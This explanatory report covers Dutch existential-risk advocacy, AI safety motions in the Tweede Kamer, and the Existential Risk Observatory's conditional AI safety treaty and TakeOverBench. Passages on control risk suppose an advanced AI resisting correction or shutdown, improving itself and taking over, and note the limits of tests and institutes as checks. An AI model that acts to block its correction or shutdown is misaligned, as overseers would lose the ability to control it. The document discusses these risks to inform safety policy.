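# Dutch existential-risk advocacy and AI safety motions in the Dutch parliament

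## Background: the Observatory, Dutch motions and how the Netherlands takes positions in Brussels

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Existential Risk Observatory, an Amsterdam foundation, has tried since 2021 to persuade the Dutch public and politicians that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Members of the House of Representatives (*Tweede Kamer*), the directly elected, 150-seat chamber of the Dutch parliament, have tabled motions on AI safety since March 2023. It is an open question whether the advocacy influenced parliament and whether parliament influenced the government. The answers depend on how much effect a motion has in The Hague and, because the main rules on AI in the Netherlands come from the European Union, on how Dutch ministers arrive at their positions in Brussels.

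The case for taking extinction by AI seriously is mostly an argument about control. Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and they have no reliable way to make sure that a trained system pursues what they intended. If a system better than people at planning, research and persuasion pursued something else, it would have a reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off, because either could keep it from reaching almost any goal. It might succeed, and people would then lose control, with extinction as the worst possible outcome. The main reason for doubt is that several things would have to go wrong in a row, and no AI system has yet put itself beyond people's power to stop it. AI may continue to depend on people for electricity, hardware and money, or developers may find and fix dangerous behaviour in weaker systems before they build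 stronger ones. AI safety research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended and remain under human control, is meant to make such fixes possible.

Otto Barten, a physicist and sustainable-energy engineer, founded the Existential Risk Observatory in May 2021 and directs it. In a post for effective altruists, who try to work out from evidence how to do the most good, it said it aimed to reduce extinction risks "by informing the public debate". Barten and his colleagues expected wider awareness to bring talent, money and new institutes to the problem, and they thought researchers were neglecting the general public. They started in the Netherlands because their personal networks were there, and at first they paid for the work themselves. Newspaper articles, public debates and a treaty proposal followed.

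### How a motion works

A motion is a short text in which the House asks the government to do something or states a view. Motions are not legally binding, but they have political force because a cabinet needs the confidence of the House, and ministers who repeatedly ignore its majorities risk losing that confidence. Motions are very common. In the Tweede Kamer's *beoordelingskader voor moties* (2022), a letter on how ministers should assess motions, then-Speaker Vera Bergkamp put the number at well over 4,000 a year and asked members for restraint. The existence of a motion on AI is therefore weak evidence of how much the House cares about AI.

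The usual route to a motion starts in a committee, which for AI is normally the standing committee on Digital Affairs. Its members question the responsible ministers in a committee debate but cannot table motions there. Under the rules of procedure of the Tweede Kamer (2026), a member who took part and wants to table a motion announces this after the minister's first round of answers, and the full House then holds a short follow-up called the two-minute debate (*tweeminutendebat*). Each party group gets two minutes, including the time to read its motions aloud. Each member speaks once, and groups that skipped the committee debate cannot take part unless the House decides otherwise. The articles on motions are the same in the 2023 text, which the Dutch House of Representatives' *Rules of Procedure* (2024) gives in English, so the same procedure applies to the whole period.

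Any member who has the floor may table a motion on the subject under debate, alone or with others. The motion must be short, clear, in writing and signed. By convention it opens with the considerations, which list what the House has noted or taken into account, and ends with the request, called the dictum. The difference matters when someone cites a motion as evidence, because the House may mention a grave danger in the considerations but request only a letter in the dictum, which is the part the government carries out.

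The Tweede Kamer's record of 28 March 2023, *Kunstmatige intelligentie*, contains a typical example. The committee debate had taken place two months earlier, on 25 January. Three members each read out a motion, and the Speaker numbered them 996, 997 and 998 in dossier 26643, the House's file on information technology. After a break of a few minutes to print and hand out the texts, Micky Adriaansens, the minister of economic affairs, assessed each motion, and the debate ended. Two minutes leave little room for reasons, which makes it hard to trace where an idea came from. But the two-month gap allows members to bring in recent news, and one introduced her motion with an article from that morning's *Telegraaf*.

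Before the House votes on a motion, the minister advises it by giving an assessment, which must come from a fixed list. That list changed during the period. Martin Bosma, who succeeded Bergkamp as Speaker, set out the current version in the Tweede Kamer's *beoordelingskader voor moties* (2024) and asked the cabinet to use it from 19 November 2024.

| Assessment | Meaning from June 2022 | Meaning from 19 November 2024 |
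|---|---|---|
| Taken over (*overnemen*) | The minister fully agrees, or the motion changes little or nothing in existing policy; no vote follows if no member present objects | Still possible on full agreement, but no longer one of the five standard assessments |
| Left to the House's judgment (*oordeel Kamer*) | The minister has no objection and thinks the motion adds something to existing policy | The same |
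| Advised against (*ontraden*) | The minister objects to the content; in practice ministers also used it for other reasons | The minister objects to the content, for example on legal, financial, practical or political grounds |
| Superfluous (*overbodig*) | Not on the list | The motion supports existing policy, repeats a promise or states the obvious |
| Premature (*ontijdig*) | Not on the list; the minister could ask the member to hold the motion over, and had to give another assessment if the member refused | The minister asked the member to hold the motion over and the member refused |
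| Unacceptable (*onaanvaardbaar*) | The minister has fundamental objections, and adoption could affect the minister's position or the cabinet's | The same |

Because of the change, the same label can mean something different in 2023 and in 2025. Ministers had been advising against motions whose content they did not really oppose, and Bosma wanted "advised against" to mean stronger opposition. Under either version, a motion left to the House's judgment is a poor test of parliamentary power, because the minister was already willing and a vote in favour may only confirm what would have happened anyway. A motion that passes against the minister's advice is a much better test, provided the government then does something it had not planned.

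Members vote later, at fixed times and normally by show of hands. The Speaker names the party groups in favour, takes the rest as opposed and declares the result without a count of hands. The Tweede Kamer's *Ongecorrigeerd stenogram*, an uncorrected transcript, contains such a vote on a motion about hospital funding from May 2025, which failed with eight groups in favour and the rest against. Finding the number of votes on each side requires adding up the groups' seats. The names of individual supporters appear only after a roll-call vote, which any member can demand.

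The first signatory may amend or withdraw a motion until the House has voted on it. An amended motion appears as a new document with a new number, although the rules of procedure don't mention this practice. One proposal can therefore appear twice in a dossier, but the House votes only on the latest version. Members often amend a motion to win another party's support or a milder assessment from the minister, so comparing the two versions can show what the member conceded to get a majority. A member may also hold a motion over. It then lapses if the House has not voted on it by the first sitting after twelve weeks, unless the House decides otherwise. All motions held over lapse when the House's term ends.

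Motions are harder to follow after they are adopted. Under Bosma's framework, when the House passes a motion that the cabinet had advised against on its content, the cabinet has to report on its own initiative, as soon as possible, how it is carrying the motion out. After any other assessment, including a favourable one, the member who tabled the motion has to ask for a response through the committee. In practice, a minister will often declare in a letter that the government has carried out a motion, and the House has no fixed test for whether it has. Joost Eerdmans, the leader of the right-wing party JA21, tried to change this in early 2025. The voting list of the Tweede Kamer includes his motions to treat a motion as carried out only once its author agrees and to create a live register of what the government does with adopted motions.

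A minister can also make a promise during a debate (*toezegging*), so that the member doesn't need to file a motion. Bergkamp announced a public register of such promises for the autumn of 2022. Members can also send written questions. On 9 October 2026 Pepijn van Houwelingen, of the far-right party Forum for Democracy, asked the prime minister about a newspaper report on the prime minister's own use of AI. Jetten (2026) replied on 26 October in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen*. Such questions need no majority, and the answers can create a written government position where none existed.

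### How a Dutch position in the EU comes about

EU laws start as proposals from the European Commission. National ministers in the Council amend and adopt them together with the directly elected European Parliament. The House has no seat in the Council, so it works through the Dutch minister. According to the brochure on European affairs by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the House receives each proposal directly from Brussels on the day it is published. Within six weeks the cabinet sends its written assessment, the *BNC-fiche* ("assessment of new Commission proposals"), which contains the Dutch position and an estimate of the proposal's policy, budgetary and practical effects. The fiche is the baseline for judging whether parliament changed the government's mind, because it records the cabinet's position before members had their say.

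The committee can then invite experts, appoint one of its members as rapporteur or debate with the minister. Within two months of the proposal's publication, it can also ask for a scrutiny reserve (*behandelvoorbehoud*). If it does, a debate with the government follows within four weeks, and until then the Netherlands agrees to no irreversible steps in the negotiations. Afterwards the House and the minister can agree on how the minister will keep members informed, for instance through quarterly reports.

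Negotiations in the Council can last for years, and ministers meet only occasionally. Before each meeting, the minister sends the House an annotated agenda that outlines each item, the Dutch position and the positions of other member states. The committee debates the agenda with the minister before the meeting and receives a report afterwards. Before a summit of government leaders, the prime minister debates with the full House. In a paper on its own scrutiny of EU policy, the Tweede Kamer (2022) noted that this is a lot of information compared with what other national parliaments get.

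A motion in this cycle is an instruction with political weight. Members can use it to make a minister press harder for something the Netherlands already wants, or to make the minister take a new position. Only a new position would be good evidence of influence, and then only of influence on the Dutch position, not on the law. The Netherlands is one of 27 member states, most digital legislation passes the Council by qualified majority, and the European Parliament has to agree as well. A minister may carry out a motion faithfully and still lose the negotiation, and the final text may match a motion because larger countries wanted the same thing. The best evidence is therefore a Dutch document from after the motion that differs from the fiche or from an earlier agenda. This written record is incomplete because civil servants do much of the bargaining in working groups between the ministers'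 meetings.

### Cabinets and responsible ministers since 2022

Three cabinets have governed since the beginning of 2022. A state secretary has usually been responsible for digital affairs, with the minister of economic affairs in charge of the business side. A state secretary is a junior minister who belongs to the cabinet but does not attend its regular Friday meetings.

| Cabinet | In office | Governing parties | Main members responsible for digital affairs |
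|---|---|---|---|
| Rutte IV | 10 January 2022 to 2 July 2024; caretaker from 7 July 2023 | VVD, D66, CDA, Christian Union | Alexandra van Huffelen (D66), state secretary, Interior; Micky Adriaansens (VVD), minister of economic affairs |
| Schoof | 2 July 2024 to 23 February 2026; caretaker from June 2025 | PVV, VVD, NSC, BBB; the PVV left in June 2025 and NSC in August 2025 | Zsolt Szabó (PVV), then Eddie van Marum (BBB), state secretaries, Interior; Dirk Beljaarts (PVV), then Vincent Karremans (VVD), ministers of economic affairs |
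| Jetten | Since 23 February 2026 | D66, VVD, CDA | Willemijn Aerdts (D66), state secretary, Economic Affairs; Eric van der Burg (VVD), state secretary, Interior; Heleen Herbert (CDA), minister of economic affairs |

The VVD is conservative-liberal, D66 is social-liberal and the CDA is Christian-democratic. The PVV is Geert Wilders's far-right party, NSC (New Social Contract) is a centrist newcomer and BBB is a farmers' party. The Government of the Netherlands' *Fourth Rutte government sworn in* (2022) and *Schoof government sworn in* (2024) give the starting dates and coalitions of the first two cabinets. Dutch News' *Rob Jetten’s team* (2026) gives the full line-up of the third.

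Van Huffelen and Szabó both led on AI from the Ministry of the Interior, where they were also responsible for the state's digital services. In the Jetten cabinet, the lead is at Economic Affairs. According to the official portfolio in the Eerste Kamer's *Willemijn Aerdts*, State Secretary Aerdts is responsible for regulating AI and algorithms and represents the Netherlands on digital policy in the EU and in international bodies. Van der Burg answers alongside Aerdts in the Digital Affairs committee. In September 2026, Aerdts told the House that the national digitalisation strategy would have to become less ambitious for lack of extra funds (Van Trigt, 2026, *Aerdts moet ambities NDS bijstellen*).

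A cabinet that has resigned stays on as a caretaker until a successor takes office. By custom, a caretaker cabinet avoids contested new policy, which gives ministers a reason to leave a motion for later. Rutte IV was a caretaker for its last year and the Schoof cabinet for more than eight months. The Jetten cabinet is a minority government, so the opposition parties can together pass a motion that every governing party votes against. When a coalition has a majority, a motion that the minister has advised against passes only if some coalition members support it.

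## The Observatory's articles, public debates and treaty proposal

The Observatory wrote most of the record of its own work. Barten and his colleagues posted progress reports on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers include potential donors and helpers, and one of the most detailed is an appeal for money. These posts are good evidence of what the organisation did and what it cost, because many other people attended the events and anyone can look up the articles. They are also good evidence of what Barten wanted, especially where he admitted something awkward. They are weak evidence of influence, because they don't compare politicians who attended the events with similar politicians who didn't, and an organisation that depends on grants has a reason to take credit for outcomes it wanted.

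### First targets and Dutch newspaper articles

When the founders introduced the Existential Risk Observatory to effective altruists in August 2021, they addressed the objection that publicity about extinction might cause panic or depression, or turn the subject into a party-political fight. They reported seeing hardly any of this in social media reactions to earlier articles in publications such as *The Guardian* and *The Economist*.

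The Observatory planned to measure its progress by counting articles in major Dutch news outlets that mentioned "existential risk" in a relevant context. It aimed for an increase of at least 25% by the end of March 2022. Barten reported the first results on the forum in January 2022. By the Observatory's count, Dutch national print media had published seven articles about AI and existential risk in 2021 without its involvement. It had added two, one in *De Telegraaf*, the country's largest newspaper, and one in *Het Parool*, an Amsterdam daily. This was an increase of 29%, so the Observatory declared the target met.

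The target was easy to meet because the Observatory's own op-eds counted towards it. Editors accepted two of them, which is little evidence of whether Dutch journalists had become more interested. The reported figure also covered only print articles about AI, a narrower group than the one in the original target, and with a baseline of seven, a single article changes the result by 14 percentage points. The two newspapers claimed about 1.2 million readers between them, but that figure includes everyone who reads the papers in print or online, not just those who read the op-eds.

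To get published, the team looked for academics to write with, hired a freelance press officer who had worked in journalism, and resubmitted articles that editors had turned down. In a 2022 update, Otto Barten reported two more op-eds in "a reputable, large newspaper", one with a co-author from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Both warned of extinction by AI and proposed modest steps that the Dutch government could take, such as paying for more AI safety research. By 2023 Barten counted about ten articles in leading Dutch newspapers, including the national daily *NRC*.

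Research funding was a sensible thing to ask of a small country, because a Dutch minister can pay for research without waiting for the EU, and a member of parliament can make the request in one sentence of a motion. In 2023, the House passed a motion asking for more AI safety research, which Barten listed among the results of the Observatory's work.

According to the 2022 update, Barten had first tried to inform the general public, but had come to think that people mostly learn about existential risk in conversation with others they trust. He now aimed to inform "leaders of the societal debate", who would inform everyone else. He had held drinks for journalists, effective altruists and prominent thinkers, and thought these events had worked very well. One leading columnist had already written about the subject, and another journalist had suggested a public debate at a well-known debate centre.

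### The debate with Stuart Russell

The Existential Risk Observatory held a public debate in spring 2023 at Pakhuis de Zwijger in Amsterdam. The main guest was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has warned for years that people may lose control of advanced AI. In a post meant as a model for other organisers, the Observatory wrote that it wanted to put members of parliament on a stage with experts on existential risk, in the hope that "the MPs would get influenced by the authorities in this setting".

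Barten's team had already met several members of parliament or their assistants, and thought that published articles, a good network and concrete policy proposals had helped them get those meetings. The team had a freelance press officer and a volunteer lobbyist. The politicians wanted to learn about the subject and perhaps get some media attention.

The evening began with an introductory talk and some documentary clips. Russell then spoke by video link and took questions from the audience. A panel of five came last:

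- Queeny Rajkowski, a member of parliament for the VVD, then the largest governing party, whose portfolio included digitisation and cybersecurity
- Lammert van Raan, a member of parliament for the Party for the Animals, a left-wing party that focuses on animal rights and climate
- Mark Brakel, director of policy at FLI
- Nandi Robijns, who had a master's degree in AI and worked at the Ministry of the Interior, which led on AI at the time
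- Tim Bakker, a doctoral candidate in AI at the University of Amsterdam

The moderator already knew the arguments about existential risk. The Observatory wrote the moderator's questions and sent them to the panelists in advance, though the audience could also ask questions.

All 320 seats were filled, and tickets were free. The Observatory had promoted the evening on its social media, through the venue and in effective altruists' WhatsApp groups, and a Dutch technology newsletter had mentioned it. Part of the audience therefore probably already agreed with the speakers, and the turnout is a poor measure of wider Dutch interest.

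The event cost less than €2,000, excluding labour, and most of that went on the venue. Two senior team members put in roughly four weeks of full-time work over about three months. When Barten appealed for donations in November 2024, he put the cost of one event at around $20,000, including the venue, travel, hotels and working hours. The larger figure is the better guide for anyone who wants to copy the format.

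The organisers chose not to invite a sceptic because they thought one might make the evening less likely to achieve its goals, and because people could hear the opposing view in plenty of other places. Several visitors told them afterwards that they would have liked more debate, since most of the panel agreed, and one forum reader suggested calling the event a discussion. The organisers still considered the decision mostly right. It probably was right as a way to persuade two politicians in one evening, but it limits what we can infer from their reaction. Rajkowski and van Raan heard a famous scientist make the case for worrying about extinction, but they did not hear a prepared case against it. In *Losgeslagen superintelligentie*, published that November in the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*, van Heezik (2023) reported one such opposing argument, that the subject plays into the hands of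 big technology companies.

Both members of parliament reacted favourably and proposed a follow-up meeting with the organisers and the other panel members. One suggested "what politics should do" as the topic. The Observatory described the two as open to the subject directly after the debate but extremely busy, with existential risk as one of about fifty issues on their desks, and unlikely to put solutions into practice themselves. It hoped they would meet more experts and use its material for questions and motions. These claims are easier to believe because they are modest, but the organisers wrote them down soon after the debate, when the two politicians had had little time to act.

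By the Observatory's own account, the House passed the motion on AI safety research before the debate took place, so the debate did not lead to the motion.

### Later evenings, in Amsterdam and around the summits

A second evening at the same venue followed later in 2023. Connor Leahy, the head of the London AI safety company Conjecture, opened it by video link, and a panel discussion followed. Pakhuis de Zwijger's announcement listed Brakel again, along with Joep Meindertsma, a founder of the protest movement PauseAI, and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, a member of parliament for D66. Dekker-Abdulaziz sat on the Digital Affairs committee and had recently tabled the motion on AI safety research, which the House had adopted unanimously. The platform the Observatory gave her may have encouraged her to continue or made the subject more respectable among her colleagues, but it cannot explain the motion,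 because she had already tabled it.

After that the Observatory worked more outside the Netherlands. Before the first international AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the Observatory and Conjecture organised an evening in London on the summit's best and worst possible outcomes. The programme included Leahy, the British member of parliament Robert Buckland and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, as well as a panel on which the investor Jaan Tallinn was due to sit. After the summit, 32 people came to drinks that the Observatory held at a café in The Hague for academics, policymakers and other experts. Barten spoke there about the summit and the role of the Netherlands, and Risto Uuk of FLI spoke about the AI Act, which EU negotiators had not yet finished.

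Another event preceded the 2024 summit in Seoul, and Barten planned one for the Paris summit of February 2025. By late 2024 he counted four debates, whose speakers had included Russell, Tallinn, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. In his appeal to donors he wrote that the events had helped to shape the summits' narratives towards concern for existential risk. He gave no evidence for this, and it is doubtful for the first summit. Barten himself had written in July 2023, months before the London event, that the British prime minister shared the concern and was putting £100 million into AI safety research.

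### From safety research to a pause

The events brought Barten into contact with Dutch politicians, while his demands grew in his articles for an international audience. TIME's author page, *Otto Barten*, lists four of these articles between February 2023 and November 2024, so their dates can be confirmed independently of the Observatory.

In the first article, *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever* (27 February 2023), Barten and Yampolskiy argued that an AI as capable as people would also be able to do AI research. It could therefore improve itself repeatedly, after which nobody would know how to change its goal. In their example, an AI that has to make a universal vaccine might work out that a virus mutates less when there are fewer people to infect, and add something to the vaccine that makes people infertile. Their proposals were still modest and mostly concerned research.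 They wanted AI companies to employ more than the roughly 100 people then working on the problem, and experts to look urgently into ways of making the technology safe or regulating it internationally.

Five months later, Barten and Meindertsma were making a different demand. *An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction*, published on 20 July 2023, now called on governments to prohibit the training of any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Regulators would estimate capability from the amount of computation used in training and adjust the limit as algorithms became more efficient. The United States and Britain could act first, since the leading companies were there, and countries could sign a treaty at the British summit that autumn. Development could resume only when regulators were convinced that a given model would not risk a takeover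 or runaway self-improvement. Before development could go further, researchers would have to solve alignment, which means making an AI pursue what people want, and society would have to decide whose values the AI should follow.

One of their arguments compared a conflict with a superintelligent AI to a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, in which an ordinary player cannot predict the moves but can predict the defeat. A forum reader made the good objection that the more intelligent side does not always win if it starts from a worse position. Anyone can beat a strong chess program that has to play without its queen, the reader wrote, and an angry bear would beat the reader in a cage despite the reader's PhD. The reader added that people know how good Carlsen is from thousands of earlier games, while there has never been a war between humans and AI. Another reader answered that an AI would have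 far more knowledge and speed. The two disagreed about the starting position, which the analogy leaves out. The objection counts against the certainty of defeat, but it is a much weaker argument against a pause, which would make sense even at fairly low odds of losing.

Governments did not adopt the pause, and developers went past GPT-4. On 16 May 2024, Barten argued in *How to Hit Pause on AI Before It's Too Late* for a later limit, with governments forcing companies to stop when AI gets close to being able to take over. He said governments should prepare by licensing developers, testing models, tracking AI hardware and setting up an international agency. He also wanted an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, because scientists did not yet agree on the risks.

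The fourth article, on 15 November 2024, turned this into a treaty proposal. Barten wrote in TIME that many people found an unconditional global pause politically unacceptable, since human-level AI might still be far off and the technology could do a lot of good in the meantime. He borrowed the idea of "if-then commitments" from a paper in *Science* by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. Under such commitments, developers or states agree in advance what they will do if a model shows certain dangerous abilities. Countries that signed the conditional AI safety treaty would promise to halt all potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. The treaty would not affect existing models or single-purpose AI, such as systems for finding new medicines.

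In 2025, just after China and the United States had temporarily lowered their tariffs on each other, Barten made the same case in the South China Morning Post article *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*. He argued that each country might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind the other, and that a treaty would bind both. Because the treaty's limits would apply only when the danger was near, the two countries would not first have to agree on whether human-level AI was three years away or ten.

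By this point the Observatory's main demand had become one that the Dutch government could not meet alone. The treaty needs the United States and China, and the Netherlands could at most argue for it in the EU and at summits. The country's main practical importance would be in the supply of chips, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that factories need to produce the most advanced processors.

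### What the treaty would require

The detailed version, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), appeared in March 2025. It reviews proposals made by other researchers and campaigners since 2023 and then sets out its own. Rebecca Scholefield worked at the Observatory and Samuel Martin was independent.

Their proposed treaty starts with a threshold for compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute usually produces a more capable model. It's also relatively easy to monitor, since it requires large numbers of specialised chips that few companies make. The AI Act has a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and an executive order by President Biden had one of 10²⁶. The international proposals that the three reviewed set limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. They did not pick a number themselves,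 but left it to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that Britain, the United States and several other countries had set up to test advanced models. The institutes would also revise the threshold and add other measures if compute alone proved too crude.

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would have to accept inspection, but the threshold itself does not ban anything. The institutes would test the model at intervals during its development, checking for dangerous abilities and trying to make it misbehave. They would need more access than an ordinary user has, up to and including the model's internal workings. They could also ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level. Some other proposals would let a joint international laboratory build models that nobody else may build. Scholefield and colleagues rejected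 that exemption.

Audits of the developer would supplement tests of the model. A security audit checks whether outsiders could steal the model, since a thief could remove its safeguards. A governance audit checks how the company assesses risks, what it would do in an emergency and whether its staff take safety seriously. The audits would follow the example of the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency visits plants, reads procedures and interviews employees. Accredited private firms could do this work because it requires less sensitive information than testing the models.

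The treaty would rely on cloud providers to find developers who try to avoid these rules, since most developers without their own data centre rent computing power. Providers would have to report how much compute their customers use and carry out know-your-customer checks like those of a bank. In one scheme the paper describes, providers record who the customer is and what the computing power is for, and report customers who fit a government's high-risk profile.

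States would also monitor AI chips. Customs records, financial data and compulsory sales reports can show where the chips go, and satellite images and energy use can reveal large data centres. Inspectors could visit sites routinely, or at short notice when one state suspects another. Chips could one day contain parts that report their location or the kind of work they do, but engineers have yet to show that this is practical. Scholefield and colleagues considered customs and financial intelligence the most feasible of these methods and the special chip parts the least.

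If the institutes conclude that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states must ensure that its development stops. The trigger in the 2024 *TIME* version was closeness to loss of control. The 2025 paper adds other malfunctions and malicious use, such as help with weapons, so its version would probably apply more often. It provides for a pause in the development of the model in question, whereas the 2024 version would have halted all potentially unsafe training in the signatory countries.

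Countries could already require some of these measures without a treaty, including security and governance audits, customer checks and reports of harmful incidents. The rest depends on political will, which Scholefield and two co-authors acknowledged was lacking. They expected that people might respond only to concrete harm, which is worrying when the risk may allow no second attempt. They also cited other researchers who think no such treaty is feasible soon, because negotiations are slow and China, the United States and the EU regulate AI in different ways. Those researchers would rather strengthen existing voluntary agreements and institutions. Scholefield and colleagues replied that the risks were too severe and crossed borders too easily, which is a good reason to want a treaty but does not make one more likely.

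### Who decides when to pause

Barten left the most difficult question, when to pause, to others. A reader of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)*, the forum version of the November 2024 article, objected to the original headline, "There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem". The reader thought it was clickbait to promise a solution and then leave the crucial details for safety institutes to work out later. Barten changed the title and answered that he wanted to outline a solution and that others would have to fill in a lot, "including the crucial question of when to pause".

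He had suggested letting a laboratory go ahead if it showed a regulator that the risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which he described as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper mentions a different nuclear figure, an American goal of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, or 0.01% a year. Whether anyone could calculate the risk matters more than the exact number. Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and cooling systems, but nobody has comparable data on AI systems escaping human control.

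The institutes would have to rely on tests, and the paper explains why tests are not enough. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's score considerably, and testers cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Test results are also hard to turn into decisions. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer difficult questions about biology and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon.

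With evidence this uncertain, the burden of proof matters a lot, and the treaty is ambiguous about where it lies. One sentence requires that the institutes be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The next requires a pause if they determine that it does. An institute that is unsure would have to stop the model under the first sentence but could let it continue under the second. Institutes are likely to be unsure about most advanced AI models.

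The institutes are also part of their governments. Barten considered this an advantage because it makes them independent of the companies, but it does not make them independent of a government that wants its own companies to win. The paper also cites the problem that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so other countries would have to accept its results. The American institute would then decide whether American companies must stop, and a Chinese institute would decide for Chinese companies. The list of provisions has no rule for disagreements between institutes. In *TIME*, Barten had named China among the countries with a safety institute. The paper corrects this, stating that China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

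In a forum comment after the July 2023 article, Barten had himself argued against waiting for tests. He wrote that the choice between testing and pausing was mostly one of timing, because a dangerous test result would have to lead to a pause anyway. He compared testing to walking up to an abyss in thick mist and planning to stop at the last moment. He also thought it unwise to start preparing for a pause only "when the evals turn red", because a pause needs thousands of employees to stop, governments to agree and the public to support them.

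The conditional treaty meets the second half of this argument, since governments would agree on the rules and build the inspections beforehand, but it does not help them recognise the last safe moment to stop. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, propose halting dangerous advances until development can continue without catastrophic risks, while keeping today's safe applications available. Nobody would then have to identify the last safe moment, but countries would have to give up benefits long before they could see the danger, which is why Barten had moved away from an immediate pause. Which design is better depends on whether institutes could recognise danger early enough to stop with a wide margin. If they could not, the conditional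 treaty would let companies continue up to a limit that nobody could identify.

Cheating is another problem. The podcast episode *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (May 2025) started from the question of how a binding treaty could work when many of the parties would be tempted to break it. The paper proposes the supply-chain checks to address this. They would be much better at finding a secret data centre than at exposing an institute that is lenient with its own country's companies.

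### Money and recent work

The Observatory was self-funded at first, and in 2022 Barten announced a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Later supporters included the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on existential risk, and the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank whose policy analyst Eva Behrens was on the programme of the London evening. Critics have objected to the sources of such funding. Barten described the amounts as modest, and in November 2024 the Observatory had enough money for about five months.

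According to the same appeal, a donor could expect roughly two articles in leading media and ten supporting ones for $35,000, and the treaty paper would cost around $18,000. Barten admitted that he could not cleanly separate media work from the rest. He also gave a conversion rate of between 34% and 50%, meaning the share of test readers who newly connected AI with human extinction after reading an article. These figures cover the cost of articles and of changed survey answers, but the Observatory has no comparable measure for the cost of changing a policy.

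The organisation has spent more of its time on research since the treaty paper. On 22 January 2026, Otto (2026) announced in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* a website that the Observatory had built with PauseAI to track how close AI is to being able to take over. The site starts from nine dangerous abilities that a group of researchers defined in 2023, including hacking, persuasion, long-term planning and self-copying. Its makers collect scores from existing tests of these abilities and link them to four scenarios, one of which involves weapons of mass destruction. The site's front page names only eight of the abilities and leaves out deception.

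The site also records how long each test has gone without a new result. At one point in 2026, the latest score on a test related to chemical weapons was 13 months old and came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that newer ones had long overtaken. The latest hacking score on TakeOverBench was six months old. The makers highlight these gaps to encourage testers to run their tests on newer models. Until they do, the site understates what the best models can do.

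In the discussion of the announcement by PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, a reader worried that careless companies would train their models to score well on the tests. Barten answered that many of the abilities have little commercial value, that companies already do this with the tests that matter to them, and that the site only collects public scores. He thought the benefit to researchers, politicians and the public outweighed the risk. If public awareness reached a tipping point, he would be mostly optimistic about getting and enforcing a treaty. His theory of change had stayed much the same since 2021, though the aim was now much larger.

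TakeOverBench does not solve the problem of the trigger either. A score of 100% on one of its tests would not mean that a takeover was possible, and Barten has acknowledged that nobody knows what level of ability would make one possible. This is partly because researchers who expect a catastrophe disagree about how it would happen. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment*, from spring 2026, describes several scenarios. In one, a single system improves itself and takes over. In another, people gradually lose influence as AI does more and more of what society needs. Barten's impression was that researchers often talk past each other because they have different scenarios in mind and do not say so, and that politicians are even more confused. The disagreement matters for the treaty because an institute that watches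 for sudden self-improvement might never warn of a gradual loss of influence.

The Observatory is now trying to sort out these scenarios with FLI and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On their project page, *Solving the Right Problem*, the three groups describe a systematic literature review with a preregistered protocol and ask experts to send in work that the search has missed. They plan to follow it with a series of papers aimed at bringing researchers closer to agreement. Barten has meanwhile returned to the question of whether a pause could be enforced, and suspects that this depends on the size of training runs.

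## Tests of whether articles and videos change minds

The Observatory's conversion rates come from surveys it has run since December 2022. Participants name possible causes of human extinction, read an article or watch a video about AI, and then answer the same questions again. Alexia Georgiadis carried out the first study. Barten, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Otto, described it there in March in *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023).

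### The first study

Georgiadis tested ten media items on ten separate groups of 50 people. She recruited the 500 participants, all adults living in the United States or the Netherlands, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Three items were videos: a CNN segment on Stephen Hawking's fears about AI, a video of Elon Musk's warnings, and one by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Three of the seven articles were in Dutch. One, from the popular daily *AD*, reported a former Google executive's warning about AI. The other two came from *Trouw*, and one of them called for a more ambitious digital agenda in The Hague.

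Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within the next hundred years, most probable first, and estimated the percentage chance that AI would do so. They then read one article or watched one video and answered both questions again. Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they named AI only the second time or moved it up their list. Barten later called the share of participants who met either condition the conversion rate.

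On average, 40% of participants became more aware in this sense, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. The mean estimate of the likelihood of extinction by AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

With 50 people per item, a result of 40% (20 people) has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The gap between the best item (32 people) and the worst (13) is too large to be chance, but much of the ranking in between could be due to chance.

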